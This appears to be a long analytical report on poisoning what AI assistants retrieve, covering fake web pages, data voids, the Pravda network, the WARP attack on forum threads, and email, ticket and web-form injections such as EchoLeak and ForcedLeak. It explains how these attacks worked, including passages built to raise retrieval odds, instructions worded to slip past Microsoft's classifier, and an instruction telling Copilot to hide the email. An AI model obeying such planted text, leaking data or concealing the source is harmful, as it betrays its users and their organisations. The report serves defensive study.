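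The deceptive page mostly affected the top of the list. With Gemma, the first recommendation broke one of the shopper's firm requirements in 75.6% of runs, up from 16.9% with honest rewrites. The share of runs with at least one of the best products in the top three fell by only about 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

In June 2026, Lasso Security, a company that sells security products for AI systems, published a test of this attack. Its researchers built an ordinary-looking site about gluten-free recipes and added one false claim, that colloidal silver (silver particles in liquid, with no proven medical use) could heal celiac disease. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) reports 5,525 runs on five models. The most effective technique was adding fake editorial articles that repeated the claim, which led Llama-4-Maverick to promote it in 92% of runs. When the researchers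 also wrote the page as a ranked list, the rate rose to 98% for Llama-4-Maverick and reached 84% for GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-R1 partly resisted the attack, and Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted it consistently.

In CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026), Eliya Saban of Lasso explains that her team kept the retrieval process and the web content the same and changed only the model. The differences between models therefore came from how each handled the same pages. Ten legitimate sources competed with the planted material, and a separate AI model judged whether each answer promoted its false claim. Some models cited the false page but rejected its claim. In other runs, the answer repeated the claim without naming the site, which left the user no source to check.

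Lasso has a commercial interest in alarming results, and the two most vulnerable models were both more than a year old. The gap between models is probably the more useful finding, because it suggests that operators can reduce the risk considerably by choosing a different model. Defences added around a model have had mixed results. In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, a benchmark published in September 2026, existing safeguards against misleading pages were largely ineffective, but a lightweight method proposed with the benchmark substantially reduced the pages' success.

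### Tests that begin with the search results

All three attack tests start with the attacker's page among the material the model can read. Nestaas and colleagues told the assistants to search their domain, because their new pages ranked too low to appear otherwise. They omitted this instruction in one smaller test, but that test used two pages that already ranked in the top five for their lab's name. They treated ranking as a separate problem that ordinary SEO could solve. SafeGEO used a fixed set of candidate products and sources. Lasso's figures show how five models handled the content they were given, but not how often a new recipe site would appear in search results beside hospitals and patient charities.

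Wen, Zhang and colleagues found the same assumption in all five academic GEO studies they compared, and only Nestaas and colleagues had queried a deployed assistant. GEO companies cannot make that assumption because their clients pay to appear in real answers, but the companies publish little about their methods.

These tests therefore measure only the last step, $P(U)$, and leave out crawling, indexing, ranking and the assistant's choice of which pages to open. If the repair firm's page produced the false answer 95.9% of the time the model read it, but reached the model in only one search out of a hundred, fewer than 1% of the people asking would see that answer. The omission matters less for an established seller who starts to exaggerate. SafeGEO's test is reasonably close to that case, because its rewritten pages replaced sources that a real shopping tool had already found. Even that seller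 might lose rank by changing the text, as Yin and colleagues saw when altered product descriptions dropped out of the retrieved set.

The technique that worked best for Lasso also depends most on the search engine, because the claim looks corroborated only if the model receives both the original page and the fake editorials. If the search engine returns only one of these pages, most of the effect is lost. Nobody has published a measurement of how often an unknown site gets several of its supporting pages into the same set of results.

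### Questions that few pages answer

Some attempts on the live web have worked from start to finish. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes one from early 2026. He had heard that a single blog post could change what assistants say, so he published an article, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", on his personal website, which gets little traffic. It described a made-up contest in South Dakota and ranked him first, ahead of some invented reporters and some real ones who had agreed to appear. Within 24 hours, Google's and ChatGPT's answers repeated the ranking as fact. He also invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping, and when the interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI Overview described two by name.

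Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed almost no earlier searches for the hot-dog question, which made the subject easy to dominate. Researchers call a subject like this a data void, meaning that people can search for it but little reliable material exists.

A data void helps the attacker in two ways. If only three pages match a query, a page from an obscure site can rank first, and an assistant that reads five pages will read all three. The model then writes its answer without having read anything that contradicts the attacker's page. On a popular question, such as which headphones to buy, the same page would have to outrank thousands of established ones and then compete with whichever of them the model also read. The repair firm's page about error code 47 has both advantages if the manufacturer's own explanation is buried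 in a PDF manual.

As with neglected Wikipedia articles, few people ask about the most obscure topics. Attackers gain the most from questions that few web pages answer but that matter to the person asking, such as those about error codes, small local firms or newly launched products. Breaking news is also a useful target, since many people ask about it before much reliable coverage exists.

An early page can also gain an advantage over later ones. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published her own article claiming a later hot-dog victory in Paris, but the assistant still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks the main reason is that other pages had already repeated his claim, including his own BBC article calling it false. Debunking a false claim adds pages that mention it, and a search engine may count those pages as support for the claim. The evidence is one pair of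 attempts, and Germain's explanation is a guess, but it fits Lasso's finding about repeated claims.

A demonstration on Chinese state television suggests that attacks can also work on subjects with more competing pages. According to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), an industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible specifications and used software to produce more than ten fake articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked the wristband highly. Fitness wristbands have plenty of real competitors, so the number of fake articles may have partly made up for not having the scarcity of competing pages that helped Germain. Both demonstrations worked, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because failed attempts go unreported.

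### The Pravda network

The largest suspected case is the Pravda network, well over a hundred websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. By one estimate, it publishes more than three million articles a year. The sites attract few human readers, and many of the articles are clumsy machine translations. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the network was aimed at the crawlers that collect text for AI systems, and called the practice "LLM grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and some cited the network's articles.

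Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues argued instead in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* that the assistants cited the network because their searches found little else. In their tests of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often while noting that the claims were disputed. The references came mainly in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had hardly covered.

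The two rates are hard to compare because the questions differed. NewsGuard built its test around claims already known to come from the network, and some of its prompts assumed the false claim was true or asked for an article promoting it. That is a reasonable way to test whether chatbots can repeat such claims, but it will produce a higher rate than ordinary questions would. The smaller study used few questions, so it could easily have missed subjects on which the network does better. Both tests date from 2025, and the assistants have changed since.

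The explanations also partly address different questions, since grooming is a claim about what the network's operators intend and the data-void account is about why their pages turn up. An operator might publish millions of articles to influence AI systems and succeed only on the few subjects that nobody else covers. A better test would compare questions that have plenty of reliable coverage with questions that have little, using subjects on which the network publishes heavily in both groups. If its pages appeared about equally often in both, volume would be the likelier cause.

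Blocking the known Pravda domains helps under either explanation, at least until new ones appear. But if gaps in coverage are the main cause, other publishers can still fill those gaps, and an assistant would do better to tell the user when it has found only one or two obscure sources.

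## Posting on forum threads and wikis that assistants already read

An attacker whose own website ranks too low in search results can write on a page that already ranks well. Reddit threads, Wikipedia articles, Quora questions and YouTube comment sections accept text from almost anyone. Text that members of the public post on platforms they don't own is called user-generated content. A comment in a popular thread benefits from the thread's search ranking, so the attacker skips the hardest step for a new site, which is getting ranked.

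The attacker still has to pick the right thread. Zhang and colleagues studied this problem for deep-research agents, which turn one question into many web searches and write a long report from the results. An attacker can't predict those searches, but for many topics the agents kept returning to the same few editable pages however the user worded the question. The researchers called the attack that exploits this pattern Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP).

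### The same pages for differently worded questions

They measure how often a page comes back with its recurrence. For an agent $A$, a page $u$ and a set $Q$ of questions on one topic,

$$\rho_A(u;Q) = \frac{\bigl|\{\,q\in Q : u\in R_A(q)\,\}\bigr|}{|Q|},$$

where $R_A(q)$ is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question $q$. The top line counts the questions for which $u$ is among those pages, and the bottom line counts all the questions. If people ask about thermostat error 47 in ten different ways and the agent finds the same forum thread for six of them, the thread's recurrence is 0.6. Recurrence measures only whether the page comes back. The agent may still cut it short or ignore it.

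This can be true even though Wen, Zhang and colleagues found that rewording a question can change most of the websites an assistant cites. Two lists of thirty pages may share only three, but an attacker needs only one page that keeps appearing.

To test this, the researchers wrote 230 starting questions, had a language model reword each one ten times, and sampled 11 topics with 176 questions in all. The topics included cancelling Comcast's Xfinity internet service, antivirus software, brunch in Detroit, cryptocurrencies, and dating apps for divorced men over 50. They chose topics where people consult online communities and a seller would gain from manipulation, so the results are weak evidence about web searches in general.

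They ran the questions through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all using Google results. User-generated pages on eight large platforms made up 16.7% of the addresses that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% for STORM and 23.4% for OmniThink. More than half of these pages were on Reddit for each agent. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, every agent retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions. STORM, which reads about 28 pages per question, found 48 such pages on cancelling Comcast but only one on weight-loss supplements, where health authorities' websites probably crowd out the forums.

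Agents that use the same search engine also retrieve some of the same recurring pages. Of the 181 pages that recurred for Co-STORM or STORM, 37 recurred for both. A single comment on one of those 37 pages could therefore reach users of both agents.

Strangers can add text to some of these pages more easily than others. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing a Roomba with a Dyson, a recurrence of 1, but only the uploader can change the video's title and description, and anyone else can only comment. A Reddit thread is easier to add to, unless moderators have locked it or the subreddit (a forum within Reddit) closes threads after six months. The list of eight platforms leaves out smaller forums that strangers can post in, though, such as Xfinity's own customer forum, which the agents cited in several sample reports.

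The results also concern wikis much less than forums. Wikipedia was one of five platforms that together supplied under 9% of each agent's addresses of user-generated pages. Wikipedia's editors would also have to leave an attacker's edit to a live article in place until a search engine revisited the page.

### Which commercial assistants cite such pages

Outsiders can see what a commercial agent cites, but not everything it retrieves. Zhang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI's Deep Research the same 176 questions. User-generated pages made up 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and three of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%). Gemini cited some of these pages repeatedly, including a YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity that it cited 19 times.

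Other researchers have found a similar gap between the two companies on political questions. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) sorts cited websites by how hard it is to publish something there, which it calls the content-injection barrier. The barrier is high for government and university sites, medium for news outlets, and low for social platforms and self-owned websites, where nobody reviews the text before it appears. In September 2025, the researchers asked three assistants about the policies of political parties in the United States and Japan. Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu repeated the test in May 2026 with new questions and a newer Gemini model (*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, 2026).

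| Questions | Share of citations that are easy to write to, OpenAI | The same, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 176 consumer questions (eight platforms only) | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| US parties, September 2025 | under 8% | 30.9% |
| Japanese parties, September 2025 | 7.2% | 19.9% |
| US parties, May 2026 | at most 0.1% | 12.9% |
| Japanese parties, May 2026 | at most 0.1% | 17.2% |

The first row counts fewer kinds of site than the others, which also include personal websites and blogs. The new questions and the change of Gemini model may partly explain the fall between 2025 and 2026. In every test, Gemini cited these sources far more often than OpenAI's models did. Mochizuki and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such sources made up about 30% of citations. Others have repeated that figure, but it fits only Gemini's answers about American parties.

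In the 2025 test, answers also tended to follow low-barrier sources less closely than official ones. Neither political study tried an attack, so the shares measure how many citations an outsider could try to influence, not how often an attempt would succeed.

OpenAI's low share may not hold for all its products. Zhang and colleagues tested a research agent built on o4-mini, and the political studies used GPT-5 with web search. By contrast, the GEO company Profound analyzed four billion citations and found that Reddit was the most cited domain across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. Profound benefits if companies worry about what Reddit users say about them, but its count covers the products most people use. An assistant can also repeat a claim from a thread without citing it.

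### Thirteen words on one page

To attack each agent, Zhang and colleagues chose the user-generated page it had retrieved most often on a topic. A language model wrote a passage promoting an invented product or service, such as a dating app called SilverPath, and shortened it to about 13 words. Software added those words to the page's snippet in the search results whenever the agent's own searches returned that page.

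| Agent | Exposure rate | Reports naming the product, among exposed runs | Reports naming the product, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. For STORM, 76.2% × 48.6% is about 37%.

The abstract gives a more alarming impression, because Zhang and colleagues write there that agents cited the planted text in 38–51% of the reports. That range matches the middle column, which counts mentions and includes only runs in which the agent saw the text. The introduction describes the range correctly. Among all runs, 22–37% of the reports named the product.

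Altering three pages instead of one raised the overall rate to between 32.8% and 45.8%. Adding text to every page the agent retrieved from one subreddit raised STORM's rate further, to 51.4%. OmniThink's rate fell to 20.0%, even though it retrieved the text in 86.4% of runs, because it keeps only the three passages that best match each part of its report and often left out the planted text.

The subject also mattered. Among exposed runs, an invented roadside-assistance firm got into 45% to 100% of the reports, depending on the agent, while an invented cryptocurrency got into 0% to 30%. The researchers suggest that the firm blends into a discussion of alternatives to a well-known motoring club, whereas a model is less likely to accept an unknown coin. Length mattered less once the text reached a full sentence. In a separate test on cancelling Xfinity, eight words were usually too few to produce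 a recommendation, but Co-STORM and STORM reached roughly their highest rates with about twenty.

Two features of the test probably make these rates higher than a real attacker would get. The first is that the software put the planted words in the snippet every time. The snippet is only about 25 words long, and search engines choose those words from the whole page, so they may leave out a new comment at the bottom of a long thread. Suppose a comment lasts long enough for the search engine to index it half of the time, and the engine then picks it for the snippet a quarter of the time. These figures are invented, but they would cut STORM's 37.1% to about 4.6%.

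Second, the researchers chose their target pages from the agents' own search records. Someone attacking a commercial product would have to guess which pages to target, using ordinary searches or the pages the product cites.

All three agents also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write their reports. A newer model might reject more of the planted text, since Lasso's tests of false health claims found large differences between models given the same pages. Nobody has repeated WARP with a newer model or tried it on a commercial agent. Zhang and colleagues could not alter what Google's or OpenAI's agents retrieve without posting false text publicly, which they considered unethical.

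### Whole threads and questions about supplements

The agents read snippets because Reddit blocks simple programs from downloading its pages. But OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have deals to use Reddit's content, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). To approximate an agent with that kind of access, Zhang and colleagues took whole threads from a Reddit archive and added about 130 words to the end of up to three pages per topic. The planted text made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved.

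They compare the results with the one-page snippet test and conclude that reading whole threads weakens the attack only modestly. The snippet test that also altered three pages is a closer comparison.

| Agent | Exposure, snippets | Exposure, whole threads | Overall mentions, snippets | Overall mentions, whole threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 66.1% | 35.7% | 40.9% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 87.5% | 75.6% | 45.8% | 30.7% |
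| OmniThink | 78.7% | 61.7% | 32.8% | 18.3% |

In this comparison, the overall rate fell by a third for STORM and by about half for the others. Most of Co-STORM's fall came from lower exposure, which Zhang and colleagues don't explain. In runs where the agents saw the text, the mention rate fell by 9 to 12 percentage points. The attack still worked in a fifth to a third of the runs, even though the agents had hundreds of words of genuine discussion alongside the planted passage.

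The whole-thread test also doesn't rely on an assumption about which words the search engine picks for the snippet. The planted text went at the end of the thread, the worst place for an attacker because agents often cut long pages short. A comment that other users voted to the top would probably work better.

After the first draft of the paper appeared, moderators of subreddits about supplements said that companies were already trying this on them. The researchers then ran another test with Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take a particular substance. Most of the substances were peptides (short chains of amino acids) and other compounds with little evidence behind them, many of them not approved as medicines in the United States. The planted text was written as if by a user who had switched to a better compound, which didn't exist.

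The text reached Co-STORM in 99 of 460 runs (21.5%), and Co-STORM recommended or mentioned the invented compound in 46 of them (10% of all runs). That is 46.5% of the runs in which the text reached it, close to the 50.6% in the main test. The overall rate was lower than in the main test almost entirely because the text reached Co-STORM less often, since the questions covered many different substances.

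That 21.5% is still much higher than the exposure in the main test's two supplement topics, which was close to zero. Those topics covered the best supplements for weight loss and building muscle, about which large health websites publish plenty. Few authoritative pages discuss an obscure peptide, so searches return forum posts instead, just as they can return an obscure site in a data void. The way the researchers collected the questions may also have raised the figure, since a question adapted from a Reddit post is likely to lead a search engine back to Reddit, perhaps to the same thread.

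### Blocking the sources, or trying to spot the text

The simplest defence is to stop the agent reading user-generated sites. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the eight platforms, Co-STORM's average number of sources fell from 12.5 to 10.2 per question, because it did not search for replacements. The reports' average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, as graded by a model on coverage, relevance, depth and novelty.

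Blocking therefore seems to reduce the quality of reports very little, yet Zhang and colleagues describe it as harmful in their abstract. They argue that the scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and hardly register the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible for a question such as how long Comcast keeps callers on hold, which its own website is unlikely to answer. But they did not measure this loss, for instance by asking people which reports they found more useful. For questions about drugs or investments, an operator could reasonably accept that the loss is as small as the scores suggest. Blocking by address also leaves company forums, small community sites and the attacker's own website open.

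Another option is to check each retrieved snippet and discard the suspicious ones. One common filter uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Some earlier attacks produced strings of odd tokens with very high perplexity, so a filter could remove them without losing much ordinary text. WARP's planted text is a fluent sentence written by a language model. In a comparison of 300 altered snippets with 300 untouched ones, the altered ones had slightly lower perplexity. The usual filter would have removed real people's posts, with their slang and spelling mistakes, and kept the advertising. Discarding low-perplexity snippets instead wouldn't help much, because the two groups overlapped heavily and many honest people write clearly.

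A language model could also judge whether each snippet looks like covert advertising. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking only user-generated pages would increase an agent's model calls by 7% to 11%, while checking every page would increase them by 33% to 61%. They did not test how well such a judge would work.

Checking the finished report worked no better. A report with the planted product resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than two clean reports on the same topic resembled each other. This is partly because the two clean reports answered different questions. A stricter test would compare two clean runs of one question. Still, an extra sentence about a restaurant that doesn't exist barely changes a 500-word report, so measures of overall similarity are unlikely to catch it.

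### What moderators see

The simulations left out the moderators who remove this text. Reddit relies on volunteer moderators in each subreddit and on the company's automated systems. Around the end of May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They blamed companies that were posting there to influence AI search, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

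Moderators' descriptions suggest that sellers now do much more than post slogans. Jacobs, in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, reports that some accounts have long, ordinary-looking histories built up in advance, and that some companies pay real people to take part. A typical campaign starts with a broad question that people have strong opinions about, such as whether vitamin D deserves its reputation, because a busy thread is more likely to reach an assistant. Brand names appear later, in the replies.

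404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a case in which someone posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses and asked for advice about their cholesterol. After people had replied, the poster edited the original post to add a link to the app. The moderator, who believed that the app's makers were behind it, eventually deleted the thread. A check at the time of posting would have found nothing objectionable. The edit also put the promotion in the opening post, which is probably more likely to appear in a snippet than the last comment, where the simulations put it.

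The new rule confines discussion of peptides and hormones to one thread a week. This probably makes the attack harder, because each new thread has little time to rise in search results. It also makes earlier advice harder for honest users to find. One moderator told reporters that spotting these posts had become a matter of pattern recognition, and worried about punishing people who meant no harm. Zhang made a similar point to 404 Media, saying that a moderator can hardly forbid people to recommend a restaurant just because an AI system might believe them.

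Reddit says that its systems now catch about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day and cancel nearly two million fake votes, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. Fake votes move a comment towards the top of a thread, where an agent is less likely to cut it off. Reddit's figures include only the spam that it found. The company also reported that users' exposure to spam fell 20% in the first quarter of 2026. Engadget gives this as a fall from the previous three months, but Kumari's *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities* gives it as a fall from a year earlier.

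Neither figure measures how long a planted comment lasts. The only removal time Reddit has announced is under five seconds, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026), but that is for hateful or violent content, and a threat is much easier to recognise than a planted recommendation for a dating app.

Older research on abusive and other rule-breaking comments, though not on advertising, gives a rough idea of how much moderators miss. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that moderators removed one in twenty such comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) reports that moderators deal with most offending comments within a day. The two findings are compatible only if the second describes the comments that moderators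 eventually remove. A comment that gets through its first day would then have a good chance of staying for years. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews told users to put glue in pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke.

Without planting any comments themselves, researchers could measure how long covert advertising stays up. For the 2019 study, researchers recorded new Reddit comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. The same method, with checks every few minutes, would show how long moderators take to remove the covert advertising they catch, and so how much of it a search engine has time to index. It would miss advertising that nobody recognises.

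## Sending email, support tickets and web forms

Employee inboxes and support ticket queues are meant to accept messages from people the company doesn't know. When an AI assistant searches them, it may give the model a stranger's message alongside the company's own files, or in place of them. An attacker needs only an address to write to, not an account or a search ranking. Reddit's moderators sometimes delete a planted comment before an assistant reads it, but an inbox has a spam filter and no moderators, and a ticket queue may not even have the filter.

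### One email to a Copilot user

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider's email take control of the assistant's answer. Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found the flaw and described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). A later academic case study, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), draws heavily on that account.

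Only a company's employees can use Copilot, which answers their questions using their mailboxes, stored files and Teams chats, and the company's internal sites.

In the attack, an outsider sends one ordinary-looking, text-only email. Copilot can find it almost as soon as it is delivered, even if the recipient never opens it. Days later, the recipient asks Copilot about something related, such as how parental leave works. The search returns the email along with genuine documents, and the model follows the instructions in it. In Aim Labs' demonstration, those instructions made Copilot put sensitive data into a web address that the recipient's browser loaded automatically, sending the data to the attacker. Another instruction was never to mention the email, so the recipient would have had no sign that it was involved.

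Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" and said it did not rely on specific behaviour by the victim. The victim does not have to click or open anything, but must still ask Copilot something. The search must also return the email, which is why much of Ravia's account concerns retrieval.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws, also gives a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft's score is higher because, unlike the US analysts, it judged that an attack could reach beyond the flawed component and alter some data. The scale rates how easily someone could attempt an attack and how much damage it would do,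 but doesn't measure how often attempts succeed. Microsoft stated that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Outsiders can't easily check that, because Microsoft runs the service and holds its records.

### Matching more questions with one message

An email about parental leave will be retrieved for questions about parental leave and little else. An attacker could study the target and guess what they are likely to ask, but Ravia writes that this gives a relatively poor retrieval rate (he gives no figure). The attacker could instead cover many subjects, with either several emails or one long email that the system cuts into passages, each with its own vector. Aim Labs sent one long email whose sections looked like guides to common workplace subjects, with the same instructions in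 each.

Suppose a single passage would be fetched for a share $c$ of an employee's questions, and an email contains $m$ passages on subjects that don't overlap. If the employee asks $n$ unrelated questions, the chance that at least one of them fetches the email is

$$1-(1-mc)^n.$$

With invented figures of $c = 4\%$ and $n = 10$ questions a week, one passage has about a 34% chance of being fetched that week. With ten passages on ten subjects, the chance that at least one is fetched rises to about 99%. These estimates are optimistic for the attacker, because the company's real guide to parental leave may outrank the false one.

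Ten copies of the same passage could take up several of the few places in the search results and push out genuine documents, though they would match no more questions than a single copy.

Nie and colleagues found that splitting long planted documents into passages usually weakened them. Here splitting should help the attacker, because each piece has its own subject and instructions.

Aim Labs also considered a subtler way to spread copies out. It found that random changes to a text's characters could move its vector a long way while, in theory, leaving it readable to a language model. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the model's score for a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. But Aim Labs didn't know which model Copilot used, so it couldn't predict where altered copies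 would land, and it used the plain version. Ravia says this was enough for Copilot to fetch the email when asked about various topics. He doesn't say how many topics the team tried or how many questions failed.

### Calendar invitations and summaries

Noma Labs, part of Noma Security, reported a similar flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, in December 2025. According to SC Media, the planted text could arrive in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document, and it took effect when the victim made a relevant search. Many calendar systems accept invitations from strangers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* adds that the attack triggered no security controls.

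An attacker doesn't need the search when a user asks an assistant to summarize a single message, because that message goes directly to the model. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) describes a Copilot flaw, published in March 2026, in which hidden instructions in an email or file could change Copilot's summary of it. A reader who would distrust a stranger's email may trust an assistant's summary of it. Unlike EchoLeak, this flaw requires some action by the user, and its severity score is lower, at 7.1.

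### Tickets and forms that staff have to read

An attacker who sends an email has to guess what the recipient will ask the assistant. Sales enquiries and support tickets remove most of the guesswork, because staff have to deal with each one.

Companies keep customer records in Salesforce's software and can use its Agentforce platform to build AI agents that work with those records. A feature called Web-to-Lead puts a form on a company's public website and saves each submission as a "lead", a record of a possible customer. *ForcedLeak* (2025) describes how Noma Security's researchers put instructions in the form's description field, which accepted 42,000 characters, while the other fields they examined accepted 40 or 80. When an employee later asked the agent to deal with that lead, it followed the researchers' instructions as well as the employee's and sent the researchers the email addresses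 of other leads.

In the test, the employee's request named the lead and asked the agent to answer the questions in the submission and draft a reply. Naming the lead made the agent almost certain to retrieve the submission. The wording probably helped with the last step too, by giving the agent a reason to act on what the stranger had written. Noma calls this wording the "final optimized prompt", which suggests that earlier versions worked less well, but it doesn't report how often any version worked. An employee who asked only how many leads had come in that day might have been safe.

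Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September, with a severity score of 9.4. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) quotes Salesforce's explanation that the fix stops its agents from calling or generating links to untrusted addresses. That blocked the way the data got out, but anyone could still fill in the form. Noma advised companies to search their existing leads for suspicious submissions, since the patch would not remove text already in the database.

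The next spring, researchers at Capsule Security also attacked Agentforce through a public lead form. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that the agent treated text from the form as trusted instructions and returned customer data by email, which a rule about web links would not necessarily stop. Capsule also found that a SharePoint form could trigger actions in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) gives that flaw a score of 7.5 and lists it as not exploited. Microsoft and Salesforce have both issued patches.

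Help desks have the same weakness. In June 2025, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger demonstrated an attack through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product, in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. An outsider submitted a ticket containing instructions. A support engineer then handled the ticket with an assistant connected to Atlassian's systems through MCP, a standard way to connect assistants to other software. The assistant followed the instructions using the engineer's permissions, which were much wider than the outsider's, and wrote internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. Blocking untrusted web addresses would not have stopped the attack, because the data never left the help desk. Waizel and colleagues, who work for the security company Cato Networks, say the problem is a general pattern and not specific to Atlassian.

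### When a ticket becomes something else

A ticket often ends up in systems its writer didn't send it to. Willison explains in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* that companies often connect Zendesk, a help-desk product, to Jira, which many engineering teams use to track their work, so that a customer's email automatically becomes a Jira ticket.

In *Pwn the Enterprise*, researchers at the security company Zenity describe submitting a support ticket that an automation turned into a Jira ticket. A developer then pointed Cursor, an AI code editor, at the ticket without realizing where it had come from, and the planted text made Cursor collect the developer's secret keys. In the help desk, the message had clearly come from a customer, but in Jira it looked like ordinary internal work. The automation had also passed it from support staff to engineers, who usually have access to more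 sensitive systems.

Instructions in a ticket can also lead an assistant to change the company's records. In another Zenity demonstration, a sales representative used Salesforce's Einstein assistant to look at cases, one of which was planted. The assistant then replaced the contacts' email addresses so that the company's messages to them would go through the attacker's server. This worked only for companies that had enabled an optional action from Salesforce's asset library. Waizel and colleagues describe, but did not test, an attack in which a planted ticket leads an assistant to add a comment to every open Jira issue, turning one outside message into many internal ones.

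Zenity found hundreds of public web forms that automatically create Salesforce cases, and SecurityWeek reports that Zenity also found hundreds of email systems that automatically open Jira tickets. These figures show that outsiders can easily get text into such systems, but not how many of the companies let an assistant read it.

Planted text may last longest in a knowledge article, a page of advice that a support team writes from solved tickets. Suppose a customer tells the thermostat company in a ticket that one of its technicians fixed error 47 by bypassing a safety switch. The conversation ends within a day, but if an assistant later drafts an article about error 47 from old tickets and includes this "fix", the company will give the advice to everyone who asks, under its own name. Deleting the ticket would not change the article. None of these disclosures documents a planted claim reaching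 a knowledge article.

| Where the text is | Whose answers it can affect | How long it lasts | Can a reader see who wrote it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email in a mailbox | The recipient's | Until the recipient deletes it | Yes, though the sender may use a false name |
| Ticket or lead | Everyone who works on the queue | As long as the company keeps old records | Usually, though anyone can invent the details on a form |
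| Copy in another system | The team that uses that system | Until someone deletes the copy as well | Only if the software copies the sender's details |
| Knowledge article | All staff, and often customers | Until someone corrects the article | Rarely, since it appears under the company's name |

### Filters for fraud and filters for instructions

Spam filters mainly look for forged senders, dangerous links, infected attachments, bulk mailings and the usual wording of scams. An email that reads like a guide to parental leave may have none of these. Reddy and Gujral assume that a text-only message with no overtly malicious content will get through. That assumption is reasonable, but mail from a new or disreputable domain may end up in the junk folder. An operator should check whether the assistant searches that folder, because moving a message there may not remove it from the corpus.

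Web forms often check even less. A form may check that the email address has the right format and require visitors to prove they are human, but an attacker who fills it in by hand passes both tests.

Microsoft had a second kind of filter, a classifier designed to detect instructions aimed at the model. Aim Labs got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the employee, without mentioning AI. Such text is hard to catch because ordinary work email is full of instructions. "Please send me the latest figures" is harmless between colleagues, and a classifier that blocked every request would make the mailbox useless to the assistant. Ravia adds that good collections of real attacks to train classifiers on are scarce. (Aim sells its own protection against attacks of this kind.)

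A false claim is even harder for such a filter to detect. Someone posing as a supplier could email the thermostat company's accounts department to say that the supplier's bank details have changed. An employee who would have questioned the email might not question the same details in an assistant's answer a month later. The disclosures described here focus on planted instructions rather than false claims.

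### What limits this route

Permissions limit how many people one email can affect. Google's *Create content schedule events and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026) states that Gemini, like Copilot, can open only documents that the user can open. To reach 200 employees, an attacker has to send 200 emails, and spam filters are good at detecting bulk mail. One ticket in a shared queue, however, can reach a whole support team.

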